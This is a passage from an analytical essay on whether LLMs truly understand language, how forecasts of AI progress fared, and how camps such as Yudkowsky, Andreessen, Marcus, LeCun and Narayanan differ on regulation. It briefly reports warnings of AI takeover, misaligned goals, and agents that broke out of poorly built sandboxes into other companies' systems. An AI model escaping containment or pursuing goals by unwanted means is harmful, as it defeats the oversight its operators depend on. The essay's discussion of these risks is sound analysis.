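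Benjamin Todd checked how such bets turned out by scoring 18 months of forecasts, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). He co-founded 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation in the effective altruism movement, and argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, so he is hardly neutral. Of the groups he scored, the general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, because what they expected within six months took between six and 18 months.

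| What people forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
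| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves an unsolved problem of the Millennium Prize kind | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | Apparently September 2026 (Todd), and no later than November 2026, with the Riemann hypothesis |

Todd's forecasts on the two tests were already higher than most people's, but he had given the mathematical problem only a 7 per cent chance of being solved by the end of 2027. He blames two mistakes for many of his misses. When progress sped up in 2024, he guessed that the future rate would fall somewhere between the old trend and the new one. He also expected scores to rise by steady amounts when they were doubling. If a score doubles from 2 to 4 per cent and the trend continues, the next score is 8 per cent, not 6.

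The record is less one-sided than his title suggests. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* looked at a different survey and found that the median forecasts were mostly close. Respondents expected a score of 40 per cent on FrontierMath by the end of 2025, and the result was 40.7, though they underestimated the result on a cybersecurity test by 20 points. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress, predicted faster progress than has occurred so far. Todd puts the actual pace at 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's, although the scenario predicted too little revenue. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect on jobs or economic output by now.

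These results are strong evidence against the prediction that LLMs would stall because they lack understanding, but much weaker evidence against Bender's view that the parrot phrase was never an empirical hypothesis. Accurate forecasts don't show that a system thinks, since people also forecast the number of transistors on a chip for decades by extending a trend line. Revenue is even weaker evidence, because people will pay for something that only appears intelligent. The mathematics is stronger evidence, because a correct solution to an open problem is an achievement whether or not anyone predicted it.

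A good record of predicting AI's abilities does not make a forecaster reliable on everything else. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, revisits *What 2026 Looks Like*, an earlier scenario by a safety researcher. The scenario's technical predictions mostly held up, including chatbots that write notes to themselves and then become agents, but its political and cultural predictions mostly did not. Whether AI will escape control, or make everyone rich, depends on politics and institutions as well as on abilities.

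### Why danger and benefit need no "true" understanding

Yudkowsky and Soares ask readers to take "artificial intelligence" to mean artificial prediction and steering, without implying consciousness or anything humanlike. Stockfish beats every human player at chess, whether or not it understands the game. On their view, if a program can find and exploit the weak points in a power grid, the people who lose electricity are harmed just as much if it has no communicative intent.

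The investor Marc Andreessen reasons about benefits in the same way. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) argues that human intelligence has improved human life, from medicine to living standards, and expects more intelligence to improve it further. He promises every child an endlessly patient tutor and every scientist a collaborator. His "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", from later that year, makes grander claims. In it he hopes for an "intelligence takeoff" that would help make physical goods as cheap as pencils (quoted in Fortune, 2023) and claims that "we are literally making sand think" (quoted in 404 Media, *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation “Is a Form of Murder”*). His firm still promotes the position, and on 1 January 2026 it reposted a 2023 conversation about the manifesto, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*.

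The functional argument is useful in politics because it lets people set aside the philosophical question. A legislator can decide whether to restrict a program that can break into computers, or fund one that helps doctors, without first deciding what meaning is. The argument also lets people who want opposite laws agree on the facts.

Critics also judge systems by their effects, but they count different ones, such as the arrest of a man by Israeli police over a mistranslated greeting. They would add that calling software intelligent attracts investment and helps companies shift blame, so even a realist who says that words don't matter should care about this one. Andreessen could have described the benefits without saying that sand thinks, so this seems a fair criticism of how realists write, but it isn't a reason to doubt that the programs work.

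### Where safety researchers and accelerationists part

The policy writer Anton Leicht says in *A Preemption Deal Worth Making* that safety researchers and accelerationists "share a fundamental understanding of the technology itself" and both want to see its potential realised. He contrasts them with the larger political forces that he expects to push both aside. He was urging them to strike a legislative deal before the 2026 midterm elections, so he had a reason to stress what they share. His claim holds up on how much AI will be able to do, but the two groups disagree badly about what sort of thing it is.

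Andreessen calls the fear that AI will decide to kill people a "category error". He writes that AI is mathematics and code that people own and control, and that it has no goals because it isn't alive, any more than a toaster is. Alan Jacobs, who annotated the essay, noticed that Andreessen had described the same software as infinitely compassionate a few pages earlier. The chess program Stockfish isn't alive either, yet it pursues checkmate relentlessly. An accelerationist can correctly reply that Stockfish never tries to do anything beyond the chessboard, but then safety depends on how narrow the program is, and Andreessen is promising a very broad one.

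For Yudkowsky and Soares, the danger comes from a difference between prediction and steering. They rely on a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which says roughly that anyone who pursues outcomes without wasting resources acts as if choosing the action *a* with the highest value of

Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes *o*, P is how likely each outcome is if one takes the action, and U is how much one wants it. Reality corrects P. Two excellent forecasters with the same information will come to agree about the weather, and more computing power tends to repair a model's mistakes. Nothing corrects U in this way, as two equally skilled generals may be trying to win the same war for opposite sides. Developers can therefore make a system much more capable without bringing its goals any closer to what they intended, and they have no simple score that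 would reveal the gap.

*Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a reply in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, objects that engineers train the model to predict but write the agent framework that directs it by hand. It adds that a weather model that could run experiments would forecast better but still would not control the weather. The weather example is a good reminder that knowledge is different from power. The point about design is less persuasive, because the model, not the framework, chooses which command to run next, and nobody wrote those choices by hand.

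Some accelerationists don't share Andreessen's view of AI as a tool. Justen reports that the founder of effective accelerationism, who posted as "BasedBeffJezos", considers himself a "post-humanist" and thinks intelligence will have to move into non-biological materials to reach the stars. He could agree with Yudkowsky that machines may take humanity's place but disagree about whether that would be bad.

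The groups also differ over who should bear the risk of a mistake. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training models on human ratings, said in November 2026 that AI systems might take over within six to 12 months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Christiano wants a pause until alignment (getting AI to pursue the goals its makers intend) and security are in much better shape. The harm from a pause would fall on people who are waiting for cures. In his manifesto, Andreessen calls their deaths "a form of murder", which makes sense only if AI would have saved them. He demands a testable hypothesis from people who predict disaster, but his own count of preventable deaths is also a forecast.

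He compares AI regulation to Prohibition, when sincere Baptists campaigned to ban alcohol and bootleggers got rich from the ban. He says sincere campaigners for AI rules will win ones that protect large companies from start-ups, much as he thinks the 2010 banking reforms left the biggest banks larger. Safety researchers think that companies in a race will cut corners unless someone makes them stop. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has published a five-part plan for AI legislation, which Mowshowitz (2026) covers in *AI #197*. To a safety researcher, this could be a rare case of a company asking for limits on itself. Accelerationists already suspected Anthropic of using safety to shut out rivals, so they can easily see its chief executive as a bootlegger.

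### Warnings as advertising

Critics suspect that warnings about AI's dangerous power are a sales pitch. A company that warns that its product could overthrow governments is also telling investors that the product is extremely powerful. Researchers who study the danger need donors to believe in it. Andreessen, who agrees with the critics on little else, says much the same about safety researchers. He quotes von Neumann on Robert Oppenheimer's regrets about the atomic bomb, "Some people confess guilt to claim credit for the sin", and writes that AI risk experts "are paid to be doomers". 404 Media is suspicious of Andreessen in turn, because venture capitalists like him gain if markets alone decide how people use AI. So nearly everyone who argues that the capabilities are real has something to gain from the argument.

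Realists answer the charge that these warnings are advertising by pointing out that Yudkowsky was worrying about how to make a superhuman machine benevolent in 2001, when there was no chatbot to advertise. They add that Christiano's pause would cost the AI companies a great deal, so calling for it would be a strange way to promote their products. Critics can reply that people risk little by demanding a pause when nobody expects to get one, and that a company head who warns of disaster while building the next model gets the publicity and keeps the revenue. This reply works better against the executives than against researchers who have no product.

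The realists' better answer is that people can check many of the claims. Todd's review suggests adding up to a year to the dates executives give, which makes their exaggeration much smaller than the critics' talk of a con suggests. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, thinks it would be wrong to dismiss believers in imminent superintelligence as charlatans like Elizabeth Holmes, whose blood-testing company sold a machine that did not work. He wishes he could, but they include pioneers of the field and people with impressive forecasting records, which is part of his reason for taking them seriously. Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the AI Hype* finds genuine breakthroughs alongside inflated valuations and widespread "AI washing", in which firms pass off ordinary products as AI.

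The suspicion is strongest where nobody can check the claims. If Christiano's 12 months pass without a takeover, he can say that the risk was real and we were lucky, and he may be right. Andreessen can likewise say that delaying AI kills people without ever having to identify any of them.

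## Views that fit neither side

The three groups cover most, but not all, combinations of views on LLMs and regulation. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, thinks that LLMs are a dead end and that fears of AI are overblown. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, has argued for years that LLMs cannot be trusted to reason, but he still wants a pause.

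The table below sorts people by whether they think LLMs are a route to general intelligence. This is a narrower question than whether their abilities are real, since Marcus and LeCun both admit that LLMs do some things very well. The dates show when each person last restated their position.

| | AI needs tight restraint | AI does not need tight restraint |
|---|---|---|
| LLMs are a route to general intelligence | Eliezer Yudkowsky (November 2026) | Marc Andreessen (his firm, January 2026), Mark Zuckerberg (August 2026) |
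| LLMs are not a route to it | Gary Marcus (November 2026) | Yann LeCun (November 2026) |

Placing people in the top row takes some interpretation. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Yudkowsky's latest warning that the methods behind the proof should work on anything people can definitely test, including making AI better at making AI. On this view, LLMs are a route to something more dangerous, whether or not they are the final design. According to *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (Giella, 2026), Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, promises superintelligence for everyone and finds it surprising that other developers' talk is so "filled with doom". He does not name LLMs as the route, but they are what his company mostly builds. His chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, said in November that he could hardly imagine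 humanity controlling a machine a thousand times smarter than people. Wang is hard to place because he asked the industry to change course but named no law he would support.

### Marcus: too unreliable to be let loose

Marcus's doubts are much older than LLMs. In 1998 he described a small neural network that had learned to copy its input from examples that were all even numbers in binary, which end in 0. When it received an odd number, it still put a 0 at the end. A child would have grasped the rule "repeat what you see", but the network had only learned to end with 0. Marcus thinks LLMs have this weakness on a vast scale, so they do well on inputs similar to their training data and fail unpredictably on others.

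Marcus often cites *The Illusion of Thinking*, a 2025 paper by Apple researchers. They gave reasoning models the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so three discs take seven moves and ten take 1,023. The procedure is the same at every size, yet the models solved small puzzles and failed on larger ones. Those models are now old. People would also make a mistake somewhere in 1,023 moves, and a model that writes a short program can solve the puzzle at any size. Marcus can accept the last point, because a program is the kind of thing he thinks LLMs need. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, he argues that later work vindicates the Apple paper.

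"Neurosymbolic" AI combines neural networks with explicit rules and symbols, as in ordinary software. In Antithesis' *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson*, Marcus argues that pure LLMs will not reach AGI without such methods, and that companies have quietly started using them in products such as Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. If he is right about the products, the success of agents supports both his view and the bet on ever larger models. But his prediction is about pure LLMs, which the leading companies would then no longer be relying on, so new achievements could hardly count against it.

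Marcus also bases his case for regulation on the systems' unreliability. In *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* (2026), he thinks human extinction is unlikely because people are too spread out and too resilient. He is much more worried about AI-made pathogens, attacks on infrastructure, and wars that AI-generated disinformation starts or makes worse. The problem, he writes, is that companies are giving more and more power to act to systems that nobody can trust, not that the machines are "too smart". He therefore wants a boycott, and a pause until the systems are reliable.

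Gary Marcus does not support every restriction on AI. In September 2026 he opposed Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar's bill to ban superintelligence, because he thinks a permanent ban by one country goes too far. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026) he asks instead for an AI agency, as he had in the Senate in 2023, and perhaps a temporary pause. He also wants companies to be liable for damage, but in *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy* (2026) he rejects the argument, which he attributes to the "technolibertarian right", that liability makes regulation unnecessary. He has not softened his view since. In October he told Fox Business that self-regulation was not enough, as Moriarty (2026) reports in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*. In November he called the Riemann proof amazing but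 denied that it meant AGI had arrived.

Marcus's remedy is less convincing than his diagnosis. He wants developers to make determinism "the central mission", and points out that no search engine has ever broken out of its test environment. But a faulty deterministic program makes the same mistake every time, and an LLM that always picks its most probable token can still be wrong. He seems to want software whose behaviour people can specify and check in advance. His argument for restraint also depends on the systems being quite capable, since an incapable agent could not attack a power grid.

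### LeCun: a dead end, and nothing to fear

LeCun has used a simple calculation against LLMs. Suppose that each token has a probability e of taking the answer somewhere it cannot recover from, and that these errors are independent. An answer of n tokens is then still correct with probability

(1 − e)ⁿ

If each token independently has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance of an answer with no errors is about 37 per cent after 100 tokens and about one in 23,000 after 1,000. The arithmetic is right, but the assumptions no longer look realistic. Reasoning models often correct their own mistakes, and an agent can run a program and fix it if it fails. Agents now write working programs far longer than 1,000 tokens.

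LeCun's argument about data has lasted better. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun estimates that the optic nerves carry about two million bytes a second. That makes roughly 10¹⁴ bytes, about as much as the text used to train a large LLM, which would take a person hundreds of thousands of years to read. The child learns from this visual data how objects fall, roll and break, which people rarely write down because everyone knows it. The comparison is rough, since much of the visual data is repetitive, but it does explain why a system could be very good with text and still be bad at housework.

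Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that LeCun left Meta to build an alternative to large language models at his own company, AMI Labs. He calls it a world model, meaning a system that takes the present state of its surroundings and a possible action, and predicts the state that would follow.

s′ = f(s, a)

A robot that can predict the results of its actions well could compare ways of lifting a glass before touching it. LeCun's designs predict an abstract summary of the scene instead of every pixel, because details such as how each leaf on a tree will move are impossible to predict and rarely matter to a robot.

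Yann LeCun told an audience in Seoul in October 2026 that AI can prove theorems and pass professional exams, while robots struggle with chores that a ten-year-old can do without training, according to 金融界's *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型* (2026). The Riemann proof did not change his mind. *« La superintelligence est en train d'arriver »* (Imperatrice, 2026) reports his joke that an AI that still cannot drive is a funny sort of superintelligence. Robotaxis do drive, but they are specialised systems that needed enormous amounts of data, whereas a teenager learns in a few dozen hours. Still, a great deal of valuable or dangerous work happens entirely on a computer, where physical clumsiness does not matter.

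LeCun told Fortune that he had "zero concerns" about the recent incidents in which AI agents broke into other companies' systems. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, quotes him as saying that the agents did exactly what people had asked and that the "sandboxes", the closed environments meant to contain them, were badly designed. In Seoul, he called an AI takeover science fiction. He said that AI advances gradually and that developing it with proper standards is safer than building jets. He added that outside mathematics and software, today's AI only replays what people already know (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*).

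Mathematics and software are large exceptions, and software includes the skills an agent needs to break into a computer. The fact that the agents were following instructions is not much comfort either, because safety researchers worry about systems that pursue an assigned goal by means nobody wanted. LeCun's two positions are also in tension. Even if LLMs are too limited to be dangerous, the world models he hopes will replace them may not be. He answers that engineers can build limits into the objectives of such systems, but he has to defend that claim separately. His company will do well if LLMs turn out to be a dead end, so he has as much at stake as the executives he criticises.

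### Real abilities that spread slowly

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, wrote the 2024 book *AI Snake Oil* about AI products that don't work. In 2025 the Knight First Amendment Institute published their paper on AI's future, *AI as Normal Technology*. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can shape through ordinary institutions, rather than something like a separate species. They also class electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the word covers technologies with large effects.

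Narayanan and Kapoor separate several stages that forecasts often merge. Researchers first invent a method, such as a better LLM. Companies then build products with it, people start using those products, and organisations finally rearrange their work around them. Each stage has its own speed limit. For example, factory owners gained little at first from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came decades later, when owners laid out whole factories around many small motors. In one survey that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, 40 per cent of American adults were using generative AI in August 2024, but it helped with only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of all working hours.

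They expect institutions to move even more slowly where mistakes can do serious harm, and with good reason. A widely used hospital program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, looked accurate in its maker's tests, but outside researchers found that it missed two-thirds of cases.

Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power, the ability to change one's surroundings. They argue that people became powerful by building tools and institutions, not by growing larger brains, and that AI is one more tool people can use. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, because chance limits how accurate anyone can be. By the summer of 2026, AI agents had matched skilled forecasters, so this prediction is in doubt but has not yet failed.

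On policy, they prefer resilience, such as better defences and institutions that can cope with failures, to keeping powerful models in a few hands. They argue that a model writing an email lacks the information to distinguish marketing from fraud, so much of the protection has to come from elsewhere, such as the recipient's email filter. Restricting who may build models would also concentrate power. Companies would still face rules. Tran (2025), in *The Age of AI Anxiety*, associates this camp with consumer protection, audits of hiring software and antitrust law. This puts them somewhere between the columns of the table.

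Narayanan was still defending the view in October 2026, on The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026). In a July lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he had added the condition that the framework is correct unless something breaks the pattern, such as AI that improves itself. Even then, he argued, no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. Yudkowsky expects AI to improve itself, so the two men disagree more about whether the exception will happen than about what would follow from it. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, explain why a middle ground with the *AI 2027* scenario is hard to find, though they have since written a joint text with the scenario's writers.

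The record so far fits the argument about institutions fairly well. AI companies' revenue has grown faster than most people expected, while large effects on jobs and economic output have yet to appear. The argument is weakest for harms that need no institution's cooperation. A hospital may take years to approve a new program, but a criminal can attack it with a hacking agent without anyone's approval. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that defenders can use the same tools to find flaws first. That works for organisations that install fixes promptly, but many do not.

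### A technology like print or markets

The political scientist Henry Farrell, the developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans reject the first question in the table. In a 2025 article in *Science*, *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, they argue that an LLM is a new way for people to use what other people know, as writing, printing and internet search were before it.

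"Large AI Models Are Cultural and Social Technologies" compares LLMs with markets and bureaucracies. Nobody knows everything that affects the supply of tin, but its price condenses what thousands of miners, traders and manufacturers know into one number. A bureaucracy likewise reduces people's lives to categories on a form. Both discard most of the detail but let people coordinate on a scale that no individual could manage. An LLM similarly condenses an enormous body of writing into a form that anyone can consult. On this view, asking whether an LLM is intelligent makes as little sense as asking whether a library is.

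Gopnik's work with children gives a reason to think LLMs lack something. She and her colleagues asked children, adults and LLMs how to draw a circle without a compass, offering a ruler, a teapot and a stove. The ruler is the object most associated with drawing, but the teapot has a round base that can be traced. Most children aged three to seven chose the teapot, and the LLMs of 2023 chose it less often. Gopnik concludes that imitation, which LLMs do very well, differs from the exploration that leads children to discover new things. However, the study tested old models, and developers can easily add a puzzle like this to later training.

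This view still gives cause for concern. Printing spread slander as well as science, and markets can ruin people even though they have no intentions. Societies responded with editors, libel laws and financial regulators, and the four authors want similar attention to who gains and loses from LLMs, including the people whose writing the models condense.

Yudkowsky and Soares also compare AI with the stock market, but to show that a market already does a little of the work of intelligence. Everyone in this exchange agrees about how markets behave, so part of the dispute is over the word "intelligence". The rest is about agents, because an LLM in a harness can carry out a plan overnight, unlike a library. Farrell and his colleagues could answer that companies and markets also act in ways that no single person planned, but that answer would bring them close to the safety researchers' fear of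 a powerful process that nobody controls.

### Working, but how and for whom?

In *Contra Literacy-Laundering*, Ray and Guest (2026) address two groups of other LLM critics, those who use the parrot metaphor to dismiss the technology and those who soften their criticism whenever it improves. They think both groups are asking whether LLMs work, when they should ask in what sense LLMs work and who loses as a result. For example, a student may hand in a good essay that an LLM wrote and miss out on the thinking that writing it would have required. Ray and Guest also argue that calling AI "infrastructure" makes its unequal displacement of workers seem natural, especially the displacement of intellectual and caring work associated with women.

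This strengthens the critics' case, because a better model does not refute it. A perfect essay might even harm the student more than a bad one, since she would have no reason to revise it. But the older dispute remains. Ray and Guest still describe what an LLM does as statistical pattern-matching that replaces the grounded processes of thinking, and somebody who doubts that description will assess the losses differently. Ray and Guest also want to keep the phrase "stochastic parrot", with a more precise meaning.

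Critics do not necessarily welcome Narayanan and Kapoor as allies either. Audrey Watters, who writes about technology in schools, rejects their label in *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (2026) and treats the word "normal" as rhetoric. Tran, by contrast, classes the two as "skeptics" who reject AI's revolutionary potential, but that description fits poorly because they compare AI to electricity.

### How closely belief and camp go together

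Bender says an email from Stuart Russell that mentioned "randomized parrots" helped inspire the phrase "stochastic parrot." Russell, a computer scientist and safety researcher at Berkeley, has warned for years about machines that competently pursue badly chosen goals, and he signed the 2023 call for a pause. He could compare language models to parrots without contradicting himself because his warning was about what AI might become.

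*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) argues that the picture of two camps, one worried about present harms and the other about extinction, is a stereotype that makes conflict worse. People also disagree about whether anyone can quantify intelligence, whether powerful models should be open to all, and how much control anyone has over the technology's direction, and they combine their answers in many ways. The paper warns that when people sort themselves into two sides, there are fewer "surprising validators", people who can make the other side's argument credible to their own side.

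They do find differences between the two camps, including in their values, their academic cultures and how much they think developers can do about the problems. They suggest that one root difference is over how likely AI is to escape human control. In a small survey that supports this, Severin Field asked 111 AI experts about safety in 2025 and found that they clustered into those who saw AI as a controllable tool and those who saw it as an uncontrollable agent. The clusters differed on how much safety work matters, although 78 per cent of the experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

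Safety researchers and accelerationists very probably think that LLMs' abilities are real and growing, partly because people use that belief to define the groups. But knowing only that someone thinks LLMs lead to general intelligence tells us little about which laws she wants, since Yudkowsky and Andreessen both think so and disagree about laws. Doubters disagree about laws too, as Marcus and LeCun do. These four famous examples don't show how common each combination of views is, and the rarer combinations may get more attention because they are surprising.

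What people believe about LLMs affects what would change their minds about policy. Marcus and Yudkowsky both want a pause, but Marcus would end it once the systems were reliable. Yudkowsky thinks a system that reliably achieved the wrong goal would be more dangerous than one that often failed.

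## What would count as understanding or intelligence

In late 2019, Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 the words "Three plus five equals" and printed five of its continuations in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). Four gave a wrong number (seven, six, ten and five), and the other turned into a story about someone called Ruby. They concluded that GPT-2 could not solve the problem, and said they would argue the same of any "pure" language model, meaning one trained only to predict text.

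OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020, before the conference for the paper took place. GPT-3 was a pure language model, trained only to predict text. When its prompt included some worked examples, it got every two-digit addition in OpenAI's test right, so the paper's prediction about such models was wrong.

GPT-2's failure was also weaker evidence than it looked. Van Duijn and colleagues borrow a distinction from linguistics between competence, an underlying ability, and performance, how that ability shows on a given occasion. GPT-2 was continuing the text "Three plus five equals", not answering a question, and a character in a novel may well get the sum wrong. A better test of GPT-2's competence would have compared the probabilities it gave to "eight" and "seven".

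Any leading chatbot now answers "eight". Whether it understands the sum depends on what we require for understanding, and philosophers had worked out most of the possible requirements long before LLMs existed.

### Behaviour

In 1950 Alan Turing called the question whether machines can think "too meaningless to deserve discussion" and proposed a game instead, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to work out which is which. Turing argued that nobody can look into another person's mind either, so people politely assume that others think. In one of his examples, the judge asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. His imaginary machine waits about 30 seconds and answers 105,621, which is 100 too low; an instant, correct answer would have shown that it was a machine.

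By this standard, answering "eight" proves very little, so the judge has to keep asking questions. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, points to Turing's comparison with an oral exam, which shows whether a student really understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion". An examiner might ask why five plus three also gives eight, or what happens if one of the five goes missing. Current chatbots handle such questions easily.

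Large language models can also win Turing's imitation game. In 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had judges chat for five minutes with a person and a program. When the researchers told GPT-4.5 to play a particular kind of person, judges picked it as the human 73 per cent of the time. They picked the 1966 program ELIZA 23 per cent of the time, slightly more often than GPT-4o without such instructions. GPT-4o was far more capable than ELIZA, so the game partly measures how well a program acts human.

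Whether a system passes the Turing test also depends on the judge. Rapaport contrasts "credulous" judges, who have a friendly chat and accept what they read, with "incredulous" experts who probe for weaknesses. He thinks Turing was right that whether people take a machine to be intelligent matters more than what intelligence really is. That is true if the worry is that people will trust bad answers, but it doesn't help them identify those answers.

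### What happens inside

Ned Block argued in 1981 that no typed conversation could be enough to show that a machine is intelligent. He imagined programmers who list every conversation that fits into an hour and keep the ones in which the machine's side makes sense. The machine looks up what the judge has typed so far and sends the next line of a stored conversation. If the judge types "Three plus five equals", it finds an entry that continues with "eight". The programmers did all the thinking beforehand, so Block concluded that the machine had no intelligence, even though it behaved exactly like something intelligent.

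The usual reply is that nobody could build such a table. Even if only two words made sense at each point in a 200-word conversation, it would need 2²⁰⁰ entries, or about 10⁶⁰. That is far more than any LLM could store, so an LLM that copes with unexpected conversations must be using a method that needs less storage than a lookup table. The same reasoning applies to addition. There are about 8 × 10¹⁹ ways to pair two ten-digit numbers, so a model that correctly adds randomly chosen pairs can't have memorised the answers. It may well have memorised small sums such as three plus five, as most adults have.

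This reply doesn't refute Block's logical point. But it does mean that good behaviour across enough new cases is evidence about the process that produces it, because such behaviour rules out the easiest way to fake intelligence.

In his 1980 Chinese Room argument, the philosopher John Searle claimed that running a program can't be enough for understanding. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rule book. People pass in questions in Chinese, and the man copies out whatever symbols the rules prescribe. His answers are so good that everyone outside takes him for a fluent speaker, yet he might hand out the character for eight without knowing that anyone had asked about numbers. Searle reasoned that a computer running the same program does nothing that the man doesn't do, so it doesn't understand Chinese either.

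Many people reply that the man is only one part of the system, and that the room as a whole understands. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rule book and work outdoors. He would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply say that his head would contain a second train of thought, in Chinese, that he had no access to. This sounds strange, but a man who can memorise enough rules to hold any conversation is also strange, and intuitions about him are not very reliable.

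Searle's conclusion applies to every program, so it gives no reason to prefer Marcus's neurosymbolic systems to LLMs. It also gives no reason to expect failures, because the answers from Searle's Chinese room are perfect. Bender and Koller cite Searle but did expect failures, so it made sense for them to test a model on an arithmetic problem.

Reasoning models write out steps, check them and build on them, which raises a different question about process, namely whether simulated reasoning counts as reasoning. Kempt and Lavie (2026) argue in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!* that it does, though they consider it brittle because it lacks grounding and common sense. Searle would have objected that a simulated storm doesn't make anyone wet. But a simulated calculation does produce the sum, so the answer depends on whether reasoning is like calculation in this respect.

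### Grounding

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked in 1990 how anyone could learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary alone. Each entry explains a word with more words, which lead to more entries. Harnad concluded that some words must get their meaning from outside the dictionary, for example from seeing or handling things. A dictionary might define eight as one more than seven, and seven as one more than six, but by Harnad's standard a learner wouldn't know what eight was until she could connect it with something like eight apples. A model that can count three apples and five pears in a photograph comes closer to meeting this standard than one trained only on text.

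Piantadosi and Hill's reply, that meaning lies largely in how concepts connect, fits numbers particularly well. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen, as described by van Duijn and colleagues, reply that people can refer to the Andromeda galaxy without having seen it because they belong to a community that uses the name. An LLM trained on that community's writing may be able to refer to the galaxy in the same way. Critics can ask whether training on a community's writing is enough to make an LLM part of that community.

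Borchmann (2025), in *Language Models Model Language*, rejects the demand for grounding as unfair. He argues that nobody insists that a calculator understand "1+2", and that even mathematicians know an axiom mainly by its role in a formal system. He follows the Polish linguist Witold Mańczak, who thought that people can define most words through other words but must take a few as given. Neither the calculator comparison nor Mańczak's view helps him much, because critics already say that calculators are useful without understanding anything, and Mańczak's few undefined words are the ones that worried Harnad.

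### Answering for what one says

Some philosophers think making a claim means taking on obligations. If a pharmacist says three boxes and five boxes make eight, a colleague may ask how she knows. She has to correct herself if she is wrong, and she could lose her licence if a patient comes to harm. On this view, a chatbot that gives the same answer isn't making a claim, because it has no such obligations.

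Birhane and McGann (2024), in *Large Models of What?*, reach a similar conclusion from the idea that language is something people do together. They deny that "English" is a complete thing that a data set could capture. They also argue that LLMs lack bodies, don't take part in shared activities and have nothing at stake.

*Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) goes further and argues that systems built on optimisation can never respond to norms. On this view, a real agent will sometimes stop when an action would break a norm, whereas an optimiser weighs the violation against everything else. But people weigh norms too, and the software around a model can halt an agent whatever the model proposes. Whether such a halt answers the objection depends on whether one is judging the model or the whole system.

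In *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, David Manheim replies that accountability is a status that society gives or withholds. Courts hold companies responsible, for instance, although companies have no bodies. His opponents could answer that a company contains people who fear a fine, and a model doesn't. Manheim's stronger point is that the standard concerns status rather than competence. A pharmacist who was bad at arithmetic would meet it, while a chatbot that got every sum right would not.

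### More than one kind of understanding

In a 2022 survey of researchers in language technology, about half said that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense. Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer, who reviewed the debate in 2023, suggested that the question may have no single answer because there may be several kinds of understanding.

People can know addition in different ways. One child knows by heart that three plus five is eight, another can combine two piles of sweets and count them, and a mathematician can prove the result from axioms. People nearly always learn the proof last. A text-only LLM can write the proof although it has never handled a physical object, so we can infer little about its other abilities from the order in which people learn.

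People risk inventing a new kind of understanding for every success. The kinds are useful only if they predict different mistakes. Mitchell's example of the dishwasher with two red buttons meets this condition because it predicts a particular mistake.

### Seven claims under one phrase

In his essay, Manheim separates seven claims that people make when they call LLMs stochastic parrots. The last column of the table gives the verdict on each claim after it was tested.

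| Claim | What it asserts | What could refute it | Manheim's verdict | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markovian | An LLM only strings tokens together by how often they follow one another | Correct output that such counts could not produce | Dead | Refuted |
| Optimization-artifact | Its apparent skill is a by-product of training and collapses on unfamiliar tasks | Steady success on tasks unlike the training data | Ill or dead | Refuted as a general claim, open in particular fields |
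| Unreasoning | It has the wrong kind of internal process for reasoning | Evidence from inside the model, if critics name the process they require | Ill or dead | Open for those who name one |
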